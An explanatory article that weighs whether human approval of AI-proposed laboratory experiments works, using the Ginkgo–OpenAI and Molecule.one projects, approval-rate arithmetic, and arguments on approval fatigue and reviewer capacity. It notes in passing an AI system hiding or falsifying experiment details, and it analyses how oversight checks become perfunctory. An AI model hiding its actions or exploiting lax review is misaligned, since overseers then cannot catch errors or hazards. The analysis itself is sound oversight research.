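# Human review of experiments proposed by AI: real check or formality?

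## What people review when an AI proposes an experiment

In an AI-proposed experiment, an AI system chooses the question, design or conditions. A person may run it at a bench, robots may run it, or it may take place entirely on a computer. Laboratories in chemistry, biology, materials science and computing now work with such proposals, and most involve a person at some point between the proposal and the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found a human checkpoint in almost every system it covered. For example, a scientist approves a hypothesis before laboratory work starts, or signs off on code before it is added to a project.

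That checkpoint takes two main forms. Under human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve a proposal before it can go ahead. Under supervision by exception, the system proceeds by default and a person steps in only when something is flagged. People who work with these systems disagree about how useful approval is. Some think experts catch errors that software would miss. Others expect approval to become a formality, and a third group would rather stop approving individual proposals and rely on automated checks.

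The proposals increasingly come from autonomous (or "self-driving") laboratories, in which software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results inform the next choice. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) traces the idea to Adam, a robotic system from the 2000s that generated and tested hypotheses about yeast metabolism. Scientists then confirmed its conclusions by hand. The paper ranks laboratories from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the system would also form hypotheses and interpret results with little human involvement. The most important change for review comes between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, a remote facility runs experiments that people devised. At level 4, the platform proposes and runs successive experiments while people oversee its goals and safety. Review at level 4, if it happens, is therefore the first time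 a person considers the plan, whereas in an ordinary laboratory a colleague has already thought it through.

### One cycle, step by step

An experiment in such a laboratory goes through a cycle of six steps. A person could check something different at each step, but few laboratories check everything. The institutional biosafety committee in the table is a committee at a US research institution that must approve certain work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material.

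| Step | What a person could check | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Scientific merit; whether the aim itself is dangerous | Lead scientist, funder, biosafety committee for some biological work |
| Proposal | Whether the result would teach anything, whichever way it came out | Lead scientist or a senior colleague |
| Detailed plan | Soundness of design (controls, repeats, quantities), safety of materials, cost | The scientist in charge, facility staff, software |
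| Run | Faults, spills, departures from the plan | Technicians and operators |
| Analysis | Whether the data support the conclusion | The research team, then journal referees and outside readers |
| Next proposal | Whether the new direction follows from the results; whether to stop | Lead scientist |

In a project announced in February 2026, for example, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI had released the previous August, to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins without living cells, in a mixture that includes DNA, salts, energy sources and machinery extracted from cells. OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction* describes a similar, later project in chemistry with the company Molecule.one.

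People set the goal for GPT-5's experiments. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, said in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) that the two companies brainstormed possible problems and chose this one together. They also chose to measure success by the cost per gram of a fluorescent protein, whose glow makes the yield easy to read, and they set the limits on what GPT-5 could do. So people made the main judgment of scientific merit once, at the start, and it covered every design that followed. Shetty and her co-founder Jason Kelly both stressed in Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints.

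Smith, Wong and colleagues describe experiments proposed by GPT-5 in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Each design filled one plastic plate of 384 small wells with four copies each of 78 different mixtures, plus standards and controls. For the first round, GPT-5 had no example recipes or earlier results. It wrote notebook entries interpreting past data and giving its reasons for trying particular ingredients. A reviewer would want to read these entries to judge a proposal's merit.

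But no human reader chose among the designs. In the first three rounds another language model, instructed to act as a senior scientist, criticised and scored them. In the next two the team selected designs at random, without scores. In the last round they graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that human experts had written. Smith and colleagues could not show that the model critic's scores identified better designs. Some of the best mixtures came from plates with low scores, and costs kept falling in the rounds without scoring. The falling costs are weak evidence against the critic, because the team made several other changes when it stopped scoring. From that round GPT-5 had internet access, data analysis tools and a paper describing the record it was trying to beat, and the laboratory was using better DNA and a better cell extract.

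The detailed plan was a data file. The sample in Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, the project's code repository, lists seventeen ingredients for a single mixture with a volume for each, including 1,200 nanolitres of ribose, 800 of nicotinamide and 100 of spermidine. The volumes add up to exactly 11 microlitres, the space left in a 20-microlitre reaction once the machines have added cell extract, DNA and a base buffer. The file gives no reason for using 1,200 nanolitres of ribose rather than 900. A full plate holds 78 mixtures, which would mean about 1,300 volumes to review if each had seventeen ingredients. A biochemist could check that nothing essential is missing, but not so easily whether the mixture will outperform the others on the plate. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint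 at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao of OpenAI described designing the best experiment as a problem with "no right answer" that is hard both to solve and to verify.

Software then turned each file into instructions for the robots. People mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials, though several Ginkgo staff also monitored the laboratory remotely. Smith and colleagues describe no step in the cycle at which a person approved a plate before it ran, which puts the project closer to supervision by exception than to human-in-the-loop review.

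The system can flag only the exceptions it can detect. At the A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory in Berkeley, robots work through the night, and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack alert when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. The student can log in from bed and check the cameras. None of those alerts would be triggered by an experiment that ran smoothly but wasn't worth running.

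In the next stage, analysis, people did more than the phrase "autonomous laboratory" suggests. In its early notebook entries, GPT-5 criticised the scatter between copies of the same mixture, which exceeded 40% on some plates. Ginkgo's scientists manually tested the liquid handling and reformulated several stock solutions, and the typical scatter fell to 17%. They also remade the most promising mixtures by hand in small tubes. The team later checked the claims in GPT-5's summary of the chemistry against their own calculations and called them plausible but in need of further experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent handling as still required.

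A mistake in interpreting an experiment's results can end up in the published paper. In 2023 the A-Lab's scientists reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American, they later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Approving each synthesis beforehand would not have settled that dispute, because it was about how to interpret the products.

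GPT-5's notebook contained so many requests for ingredients the laboratory did not stock that the team had it rank them. The team then bought what was commercially available and added it to the permitted list, so the last step affected the first. This gave people real control with little effort, because deciding which ingredients to stock settles part of the safety question for every later design. Fox and Martens recommend the same approach for autonomous platforms generally, with limits on permissible objectives, reagents and steps, and human checkpoints reserved for high-risk actions. For remote laboratories that run other people's experiments, they think review is feasible when a customer submits a protocol, before anything runs.

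### What the format check could and could not catch

With no person approving plates, the main barrier between a design and the robots was a format check: an automatic test that a proposal is complete and that the equipment can run it. Ginkgo's staff wrote it with Pydantic, a programming library that tests whether data fit a declared structure. It had three parts:

- For the whole plate, it tested the geometry and layout, the reserved columns, and the number and placement of controls.
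- For each mixture, it tested that the design included the required number of copies.
- For each list of ingredients, it tested that the laboratory stocked them and that the volumes fell within the allowed range.

Smith and colleagues call this a filter for "scientific validity". That is partly accurate, because the filter rejects plates without controls, which are bad science. The rest of the filter checks whether the robots can carry out the instructions. OpenAI more modestly describes it as protection against "paper experiments" that read well but that no robot could perform. The rules that Smith and colleagues list do not cover whether a mixture can make protein, whether it differs usefully from the last thousand, or whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

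The team found two plates with fundamental flaws that had passed the format check. In one, GPT-5 lowered the listed amount of a buffer to make room for more of other ingredients, but the machines add a fixed dose of that buffer to every well. The wells therefore received more than the 20 microlitres listed in the file. The team then added a rule against this. In the other, GPT-5's code for converting nanolitres to microlitres divided by a million instead of a thousand. Every well ended up with glucose and ribose but none of the building blocks of nucleic acids, and the plate produced no protein. Nobody had thought to write a rule for this error, but any biochemist who opened the file would have seen the problem at once.

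Two of the 480 plates were bad, a rate of 0.4%, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign that the system designed experiments remarkably well. But for each round they had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed the check, so the rate measures errors that got past the check, not how often GPT-5 made mistakes. It also includes only errors bad enough to spoil a plate, so a sound plate of pointless mixtures would not count.

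The sources disagree on the number of plates. The paper's results section gives 480 plates and 29,527 distinct mixtures over six rounds. OpenAI gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures, and the paper's discussion section also gives those larger totals without explaining the difference. The smaller figures probably cover the designs GPT-5 made in the six rounds and the larger ones everything the project ran, but neither document confirms this. The later tests on coarser 96-well plates don't explain the gap, because a Ginkgo press release reprinted by ManufacturingTomorrow describes the 580-odd plates as 384-well ones. The extra plates were not obviously unusual either, since both pairs of figures work out to about 62 mixtures per plate. For the error rate, 480 is the right denominator because Smith and colleagues counted their two failures among those 480 plates.

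On either count, the volume is hard for a person to read. Olsen and colleagues tested 1,231 combinations in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (2025), which held the previous record. GPT-5's six rounds covered about 24 times as many, and the best combination made the protein for $422 a gram, down from $698. Scientific American reports that GPT-5 took about an hour to analyze one set of results and propose the next experiments. If a person had read every mixture before it was tested, that review would have determined how fast the whole project moved.

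### Why an approval rate proves nothing

Suppose a laboratory has a person review AI-proposed experiments before its robots run them, and a year later someone asks whether the review works. The share of proposals the reviewer approved is nearly useless for answering this, as a little arithmetic shows, even though it is the easiest number to produce.

Two quantities describe how well a reviewer tells flawed proposals from sound ones. The hit rate is the share of flawed proposals the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound proposals the reviewer stops. Effective review needs both a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%.

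Suppose two reviewers each see the same 1,000 proposals, 20 of them flawed. The first reads nothing and rejects 3% at random. This reviewer rejects 30 proposals, including 0.6 flawed ones on average, and has about a 54% chance of stopping none of the 20. The second works carefully and rejects 60% of the flawed proposals (12) and 1.8% of the 980 sound ones (about 18). That is also about 30 rejections, so both reviewers have an approval rate of about 97%.

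| | Rejects 3% at random | Reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals stopped (of 20) | 0.6 | 12 |
| Sound proposals stopped (of 980) | 29.4 | 17.6 |
| Approval rate | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Flawed share of what then runs | 2.0% | 0.8% |

The numbers are invented but the problem is general. If $p$ is the share of proposals that are flawed, $H$ the hit rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then the rejection rate is

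$$r = pH + (1-p)F.$$

That is one equation with two unknowns, even if $p$ is known. If 2% of 1,000 proposals are flawed and 3% are rejected, the hit rate could be anything from zero to 100%, because the 30 rejections might include none of the 20 flawed proposals or all of them. Approval rates in coding tools, where a user clicks to let an AI agent run a command, have the same problem.

Counting correct decisions does not help much either. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 proposals is right 980 times, or 98%, while the careful reviewer above is right about 974 times. When flaws are rare, the reviewer who approves everything scores higher on accuracy than the one who catches 12 of the 20 flaws. The better choice for a laboratory depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a needless delay. At Ginkgo, a missed flaw meant a lost plate. In work with a dangerous pathogen, it could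 do much more harm, and a laboratory might accept many false alarms to avoid it.

Ding and colleagues reach the same conclusion from research on how people use machine advice. They argue that a review stage that records only accept or reject gives no evidence that the reviewer told good proposals from bad ones, because a carefully approved proposal looks the same in the record as a rubber-stamped one. Their survey concentrates on computing research, but the argument does not depend on the field. Such a record can hide perfunctory review, which is review that someone carries out and records but that would not have stopped a bad proposal.

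To do better, a laboratory has to know which proposals were flawed, but it learns this only in part from ordinary operation. Flaws in approved proposals may be discovered after the experiment runs, as they were with the two plates at Ginkgo. Rejected proposals never run, so usually nobody learns whether the rejection was right. When flaws are rare, the sample is also very small. If a person had approved all of GPT-5's 480 plates, the estimate of that person's hit rate would have been based on two cases.

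### Cannot judge, does not look, cannot refuse

A low hit rate can come from three different failures, and they need different remedies.

A reviewer may be unable to judge a proposed experiment, even with more time and better intentions, because the necessary knowledge is missing or perhaps does not exist yet. This was true of much of the Ginkgo project, where the team ran thousands of mixtures because nobody could say in advance which would work. A reviewer may also be reviewing the wrong material. Ding and colleagues describe a study of a coding agent that never completed the full task when its human reviewers saw only the visible output, because the faults were in the code and people could not trace them from the results. Once the code was visible, the work converged. Similarly, the error in the glucose and ribose plate was in a line of unit conversion, and someone who read only a notebook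 entry explaining the idea behind the plate might well have approved it.

Alternatively, a reviewer may know enough to spot an obvious flaw but never open the file, or scroll past it after seeing hundreds of others that month. Training will not help this reviewer, but fewer requests or more time for each might. Automation may even free some of that time. Shetty told Michigan Public that she used to rush her designs to get to the pipetting, and that she now spends longer on them because a robot does the pipetting overnight.

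The third failure is that the reviewer sees the flaw but has no power to refuse the experiment. A technician may have orders to run whatever arrives, or a committee's objection may count only as advice. Ding and colleagues draw a related distinction between being able to tell good advice from bad and acting on the difference. However, a person with full authority to refuse can also fail to act out of deference or haste.

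One episode at Ginkgo shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart from outside. Scientific American reports that GPT-5, given new ingredients, once included so many that its design called for a negative volume of water. Technicians saw the problem and ran the experiment anyway, at a slightly larger volume than the design specified. This is presumably the overfilled plate that Smith and colleagues describe, although they write that the team discovered the flaw after the run. If the magazine's version is right, people with enough knowledge to recognise the flaw did so and still allowed the experiment to go ahead. They may have had no say, or they may have sensibly judged that a slightly overfull well would do no harm and that the data might still be useful.

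## The case that expert review works

People who want experts to keep approving AI-proposed experiments argue mainly that specialists notice problems that software misses, that someone has to answer for what a laboratory does, and that people who know the field should decide how to use scarce laboratory time. Their best-documented example is a chemistry project that OpenAI and Molecule.one announced in June 2026. Chemists at Molecule.one chose which proposals to test, corrected the plans and gave the final go-ahead, whereas at Ginkgo apparently nobody approved a plate before it ran.

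### Choosing four proposals out of thousands

The project linked OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI, which runs an automated laboratory. According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), the project had the open-ended goal of improving one of several important types of reaction. Scientists wrote the prompts, and GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals.

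The published result concerns Chan–Lam coupling, a copper-catalysed reaction that can join a nitrogen atom in one molecule to a carbon atom in another. Many medicines contain such bonds. The reaction has historically given low yields when the nitrogen belongs to a primary sulfonamide, a chemical group found in anticancer drugs, antimicrobials and diuretics. One reason is that the other ingredient, a boronic acid, tends to break down before it can react.

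OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, an edited account of GPT-5.4's reasoning, shows where chemists stepped in. The model ranked its own proposals on criteria such as novelty and tractability, and at the end of each phase the chemists read a short list of the highest-ranked ones. After the first phase, they suggested keeping the same starting materials and exploring different reaction conditions. After the second, they asked the model to keep the plan's structure and refine small design choices. Finally, they picked four proposals for the laboratory.

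One of the four was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, a stable compound that chemists already used in other copper reactions. The chemists found the idea surprising and interesting. *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, the preprint on the chemistry by Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, reports that Patrick Lam, one of the reaction's two namesakes, had tried TEMPO in early work. It only occasionally did better than oxygen, and few chemists returned to it. A reviewer who went by precedent alone could easily have rejected the proposal.

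One argument for expert review is that laboratory time is scarce. Testing the TEMPO idea took 10,080 reactions in two rounds. If the system had generated only 2,000 proposals, testing them all at that rate would have taken about 20 million reactions. Someone or something has to narrow the list, and defenders of expert review want people who know the chemistry to make the final selection.

### How the chosen proposals turned out

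Molecule.one's laboratory tested 96 pairs of starting materials (eight boronic acids with twelve sulfonamides) under 53 sets of conditions in the first round and 52 in the second. The table compares the best TEMPO conditions in each round with reactions that had no added oxidant.

| | No added oxidant | With TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| First round: mean yield | 12.2% | 19.6% |
| First round: reactions above 30% yield | 9.9% | 26.6% |
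| Second round: mean yield | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Second round: reactions above 30% yield | 15.6% | 37.5% |

Most of the other nine oxidants lowered the yield or made no significant difference. TEMPO also reduced the breakdown of the boronic acids. The improvement is useful but modest, since five in eight reactions still yielded 30% or less under the best conditions.

Chemists then repeated 14 pairs by hand at a larger scale. TEMPO raised the yield in 11 of them and more than doubled it in eight. The pairs came in two batches, and the later batch is the fairer test. For the first batch, the chemists picked four pairs that had already done relatively well with TEMPO in the automated screen, and three improved. The second batch used equal amounts of copper with and without TEMPO, and nine of its ten boronic acids were new to the project. TEMPO raised the yield in eight of the ten pairs. In one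 of the other two, it cut the amount of product by about three-quarters.

Experiments supported two of the other three proposals that the chemists chose and disproved the third, although OpenAI was still analysing those results when it announced the project. The disproved proposal does not count as a mistake by the reviewers, because an experiment can be worth running even if its result is negative.

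Three of the four selected proposals succeeded, which could equally reflect good selection or a short list so strong that almost any choice would have done well. Nobody tested a comparison group, such as four proposals picked at random from the same list, to tell these explanations apart.

### What the chemists corrected

The clearest example of specialists catching a possible problem in this project is the decision to drop dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), a common solvent. It was the largest of the human corrections to the plan, which OpenAI calls slight. The chemists were concerned that DMSO could react with the stronger oxidants in the experiment. Those oxidants were there for comparison with TEMPO, so a solvent that used them up would have made the comparison unfair. Using DMSO would probably have mattered less for the comparison between TEMPO and no oxidant.

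According to OpenAI's account of its reasoning, GPT-5.4 had already removed hydrogen peroxide from its list of oxidants, partly because it could oxidise DMSO. But its final plan used DMSO and water for every reaction, including those with another peroxide and with persulfate. The chemists removed the solvent instead, and the laboratory later tested hydrogen peroxide.

A format check like Ginkgo's would have missed this problem, because DMSO is an ordinary solvent that a robot can dispense in permitted amounts. The problem was combining it with particular oxidants. A programmer could add a rule against that combination, but only after someone had thought of it.

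The other differences between GPT-5.4's final plan and the experiment are harder to credit to anyone.

| | GPT-5.4's final plan | First round as run |
|---|---|---|
| Boronic acids × sulfonamides | 50 × 10 | 8 × 12 |
| Sets of conditions | 10 | 53 |
| Total reactions | 5,000 | 5,088 |
| Solvent with TEMPO | DMSO and water | DMA and diglyme in the best condition |
| Base with TEMPO | Caesium fluoride | Potassium carbonate in the best condition |
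| Copper with TEMPO, relative to sulfonamide | 1% | 10% in the best condition |

The low copper level was central to GPT-5.4's hypothesis. Its proposal was meant to test whether oxidants would rescue the reaction when copper was scarce, but the best recipe in the second round used 20% copper. Maria, which translated the chosen proposals into detailed laboratory instructions, may have made some of the changes. Others may have come from the chemists or the limits of the equipment. Neither OpenAI nor Rzymkowski and colleagues say who changed what.

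Approving a proposal is little check on an experiment that later changes. OpenAI says that chemists reviewed the experimental plans as well as choosing the proposals. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, quotes Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, who says something similar: "Humans gave the final go-ahead on experiments, making minor corrections to experimental procedures." So the chemists probably saw something close to the experiments that were run.

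The short lists also gave the chemists less control over the discovery than the outcome might suggest. GPT-5.4's plan at the end of the second phase named six oxidants to add, but TEMPO was not among them. The model brought TEMPO back in the third phase, after the chemists had asked only for polish, and treated it as a probe that might help or hinder the reaction. So at the second checkpoint the chemists backed a line of research whose plan did not include the ingredient that made it succeed, though they did see TEMPO before they made their final choice.

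### What other laboratories leave to experts

Tests of AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, compare results with and without an expert more directly. AutoLabs turns a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for a laboratory robot called Big Kahuna. Writing those instructions normally requires both a scientist's and an engineer's knowledge, and few people have both. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the developers tried 20 versions of the system, ten times each, on five experiments of increasing complexity.

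AutoLabs produced significantly better results with an expert systems engineer than alone, but it did worse when non-experts answered its clarifying questions than when it relied on its own judgement. A person who doesn't understand a question can give a wrong answer, which the system then follows. These results support the defenders' insistence on specialists and count against laboratories that ask whoever is available to sign off.

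But even the expert missed errors. Some instructions lacked a stirring speed, some values for vial caps went to the wrong plate, and an unintended delay disabled a timed experiment. These are mistakes in the details of a long procedure, like the unit conversion that spoiled a plate at Ginkgo. The comparison also covers only one laboratory and one instrument, and the engineer helped shape the instructions, which is different from approving a finished plan.

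The developers kept human review before execution, alongside other safeguards such as automatic checks of quantities and hardware limits. Their tests show why they might want human review. The procedure improved when the system checked its own work against a list of criteria. Checks without a list were better at finding wrong chemical amounts but could also introduce needless steps, such as adding water twice. Giving the system previously validated procedures improved one version but made another worse.

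Google divides the work in a similar way. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026) describes AI agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and use the results to design the next batch. The company reports finding molecules that bind tightly to proteins involved in cancer. Zhang Mengran's article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* ("Designing, experimenting and correcting errors all by itself", 2026), explains the safeguards. Software called VERID keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending instructions to the robot, it checks for collisions, mismatched containers and attempts to draw liquid from an empty well.

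Scientists still have to review the molecular sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot. According to Zhang Mengran, Google's reason is that the system is a research prototype, not a mature product. This division of work also makes practical sense, because a digital copy of the bench can reveal an empty well but not a badly designed experiment.

In one test with the protein myoglobin, the system appeared to have found a better molecule. An experiment with controls then showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Zhang Mengran does not say whether a person or the system added the controls, so the episode cannot be counted as a success for expert review. But a biologist reading the protocol beforehand might have noticed that controls were missing.

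Experts can also contribute without approving experiments one at a time. Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago built software that monitors an autonomous laboratory's progress and alerts experienced researchers when performance declines. The researchers then decide whether to change strategy or adjust the range of designs. University of Chicago's *'AI advisor' helps scientists steer autonomous labs* reports that the resulting polymer conducted 150% better, on the team's measure, than polymers made with the previous leading technique. Because this comparison is with an older technique rather than the same laboratory running without researchers, it cannot show how much the human decisions added.

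In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to start the day by reviewing the experiments that their agents ran overnight. She still sees people directing the work, but they would judge an experiment after it has used up its materials. Reviewing afterward may be good enough for an analysis on a computer, which costs little to repeat, but it does nothing to stop a dangerous reaction.

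### Someone has to answer for the experiment

The accountability argument does not depend entirely on how many errors reviewers catch. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025), a review of the technology and its policy implications, contains the fullest version. Tobias and Wahab, who work at the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, propose that people who know an autonomous experiment should be responsible for its safety and security whenever it runs, and should approve all its plans and executable code.

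They want reviewers to consider:

- the hazards of the chemicals and other raw materials;
- how the laboratory would detect and contain a spill, and shut down safely;
- the sequences of biological molecules and the identity of any strains;
- how materials will be handled, mixed and thrown away.

After approval, the AI system should be unable to change the plans or code. A supervisor should also be able to stop a run if it shows signs of malicious behaviour, such as the system hiding or falsifying details of an experiment.

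Tobias and Wahab point out that no legal system holds a machine liable for damages, so liability can deter carelessness only if it falls on people. If nobody is closely connected to what the machine did, an operator can blame an accident on "AI or machine failure", and injured people have a harder time getting compensation. Tobias and Wahab also warn that a single well-publicised accident could hold back the whole field.

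The case for prior approval is stronger when experiments involve biology or run in remote laboratories. Autonomous laboratories usually handle small quantities, which limits the damage from a chemical accident, but an organism that escapes can multiply. When the laboratory is far from the team in charge, a knowledgeable person is less likely to notice a problem in time to stop it.

Liability gives a reviewer a reason to be careful, but not the knowledge to recognise a flaw or the time to look for one. It also may not require a signature on every plan, because the law could hold a laboratory or its director liable for everything its machines do. A defender could answer that people who sign a plan read it more carefully because they know they cannot later plead ignorance. That is plausible, but Tobias and Wahab offer no evidence that signing has this effect in autonomous laboratories.

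Their checklist is also about safety and security, so a reviewer could complete every item and still approve a safe experiment with no scientific value. The argument from accountability therefore supports checking for hazards much more strongly than it supports having people judge scientific merit.

Tobias and Wahab think autonomous laboratories could improve safety overall because human workers are fallible, inattentive and tired. They still want a person to decide, because they do not think AI is trustworthy enough to be left in charge of safety. They also consider human approval critical to the long-term acceptance of these laboratories, so they want developers to make plans easier to review, with symbols and short summaries in plain language.

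### Missing numbers and a reply

No figure is available for the share of problems that reviewers caught in any of these projects. OpenAI says the work with Molecule.one took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March to sharing the results with outside experts on 4 June. It does not say how many hours the chemists spent reviewing, how many proposals were on their short lists, or why they turned any down. Rzymkowski and colleagues report the chemistry in detail but do not discuss the AI system's role or the review of its proposals. The DMSO correction shows that the chemists caught at least one problem, but the number they missed is unknown.

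The four outside chemists who assessed the preprint supported the view that its result was new and worth sharing. But they judged a finished result, so their assessment doesn't show whether reviewing proposed experiments works. According to Buntz, Molecule.one has published its protocols and tables of conditions but has no plans to release the raw data from the automated reactions. That makes it harder for outsiders to look for flaws the team overlooked.

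The chemists also had unusually good reasons to pay attention. They were choosing a handful of proposals for a prominent project, with their names on the paper and months of work to follow. Someone who approves dozens of routine plans a week has less at stake and less time for each. The Molecule.one project therefore shows what review can look like under favourable conditions, but it is weak evidence about routine review.

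The chemists also deserve limited credit for the selection, because GPT-5.4's ranking had already eliminated nearly all the proposals. If the system generated 2,000 proposals and showed the chemists 20 (both numbers are invented), software rejected 99% of them. The chemists could discard bad proposals that ranked highly, but could not recover good ones that ranked too low to be shown. The Ginkgo team could not show that a model's scores identified better designs. OpenAI and Molecule.one have not published a test of GPT-5.4's ranking, such as having chemists read a random sample of the proposals it rejected.

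Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, questions how much careful selection will matter. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, he says he thinks the model would probably have given TEMPO a lower priority, and never found the effect, if the laboratory had had capacity for fewer reactions. When experiments are cheap, he suggests, scientists may do better to test hundreds of plausible ideas in parallel than to choose a few with care. This weakens the argument that scarce laboratory time justifies expert review, at least for small and safe reactions. His point has less force where each test takes months or uses animals or rare materials, and it does not affect the case for checking hazards.

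When critics complain that these are small projects with motivated specialists, defenders can reasonably reply that this is the kind of review they recommend. Tobias and Wahab ask for people with knowledge of the experiment, and the AutoLabs results suggest that people without it can do harm. On this view, a laboratory that sends hundreds of plans to a distracted technician is at fault and has not fairly tested expert review.

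The Molecule.one project also shows how a few people can review a large experiment. The 5,088 reactions in the first round formed a grid, so a chemist could understand the whole design by checking 53 sets of conditions and 20 starting materials, 73 items in all. A reviewer could see the DMSO problem this way because the solvent appeared in the plan's general description. Ginkgo's plates were much harder to summarize because each of the 78 mixtures on a plate could have its own recipe.

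The reply works best where one decision covers many similar experiments. It does not supply the missing hit rate, and it is hard to reconcile with the breadth of Tobias and Wahab's rule, which applies to every plan and all the code in any autonomous laboratory. At Ginkgo, following that rule would have meant finding people who knew the biochemistry well enough to approve 480 different plates.

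## The case that review becomes a formality

People who expect approval to become a formality usually accept that a motivated specialist can catch errors, but they worry that the same specialist will miss them after months of approving proposals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." They write about AI agents in general, meaning systems that carry out many steps of a task without a person directing each one. An agent's user has to get a job done while also approving the agent's actions, following its plan and anticipating harm, and the agent produces reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests, users stop looking closely at what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Users also gradually lose the skill they need to notice mistakes, because the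 agent now does the work.

Most of their evidence comes from people who use chatbots or supervise coding agents. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) applies their argument to science. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that a team of agents can make thousands of decisions between a supervisor's checks, and that reviewing every step would erase much of the benefit of using agents.

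In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, two sociologists and a law scholar (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) ask how people can stay "meaningfully engaged" with discovery systems whose workings they cannot inspect. They worry that AI will produce more than people can review, that the models' complexity will discourage people from challenging them, and that the authority of computation will suppress dissent. But as their title suggests, they are more hopeful than Mitchell and colleagues. In the dispute over the A-Lab's new materials, the outside chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop found the errors by reanalysing published results, which took expertise no AI system had replaced. However, *Nature* published the formal correction only in 2026, more than two years after the original paper.

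Da Silva and colleagues contrast the A-Lab with a successful project in which people checked the AI's candidates. The contrast is weak because the reference they give for that project has the same lead authors as the A-Lab paper and almost the same title, so the two may well be the same project.

Together, these arguments describe a chain of causes that turns review into a formality. Reviewers don't have time to review every proposal, and some proposals fall outside their specialty. The system's good record makes close reading seem unnecessary. Reviewers need time and reasons to refuse a proposal but not to approve it. If something then goes wrong, the reviewer who approved it still gets the blame.

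### More proposals than reviewing hours

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the problem of volume as a simple inequality. If $V$ is the number of items to review in a given period, $L$ the time each one needs and $C$ the hours that reviewers have, then proper review is possible only if

$$V \times L \le C.$$

When the left side is larger, some items go unread or each gets less attention.

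Smith and colleagues report that the last round of the Ginkgo project had 7,809 mixtures on 128 plates. The table shows how long one person would have needed to review that round, and the last three rounds together, based on assumed times per item.

| What the reviewer reads | Number | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mixture, last round | 7,809 | 2 minutes | 260 hours |
| Every plate, last round | 128 | 30 minutes | 64 hours |
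| Every mixture, last three rounds | 15,264 | 2 minutes | 509 hours |
| Every plate, last three rounds | 238 | 30 minutes | 119 hours |

The last three rounds took two months, or about 350 working hours for one full-time employee. At two minutes per mixture, one reviewer could not have read every mixture in that time, but at half an hour per plate, they could have looked at every plate in about a third of it. Those rates allow only about seven seconds for each ingredient in a mixture of seventeen, and 23 seconds for each mixture on a plate of 78.

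A project of this size could have found 64 hours. But would they have been worth it? Reviewing all 480 plates for half an hour each would have taken 240 hours, and the team knows of only two plates with fundamental flaws. Even a reviewer who caught both would have spent 120 hours for each plate saved. A manager could reasonably decide to skip the review, or keep it and allow five minutes per plate. Review can therefore become perfunctory through ordinary budgeting, even if nobody is lazy or tired. (The calculation leaves out any pointless but harmless designs that a reviewer might also have stopped.)

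The pace also increased during the project. The first three rounds produced 242 plates in about four months, and the last three produced almost as many in two. Naito shows why hiring struggles to keep up with that kind of growth. Suppose reviewers start with $s$ times the hours they need, their hours stay fixed, and the workload grows at a rate $g$ each year. They run out of time after

$$t^* = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

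years. With twice the necessary hours and 30% annual growth, that is 2.6 years, and doubling the staff again buys only another 2.6. Halving the growth rate to 15% extends the original 2.6 years to about five. Hiring a fixed number of people every year postpones the problem further but does not prevent it.

However, Naito limits this argument to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent examination and peer review. A laboratory decides how many proposals its AI system generates and how many its robots run, so it can slow down when its reviewers fall behind. Overload in a laboratory is therefore partly a choice, and anyone who argues that review will decay there has to explain why laboratories would keep overloading their reviewers.

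### Plans outside the reviewer's field

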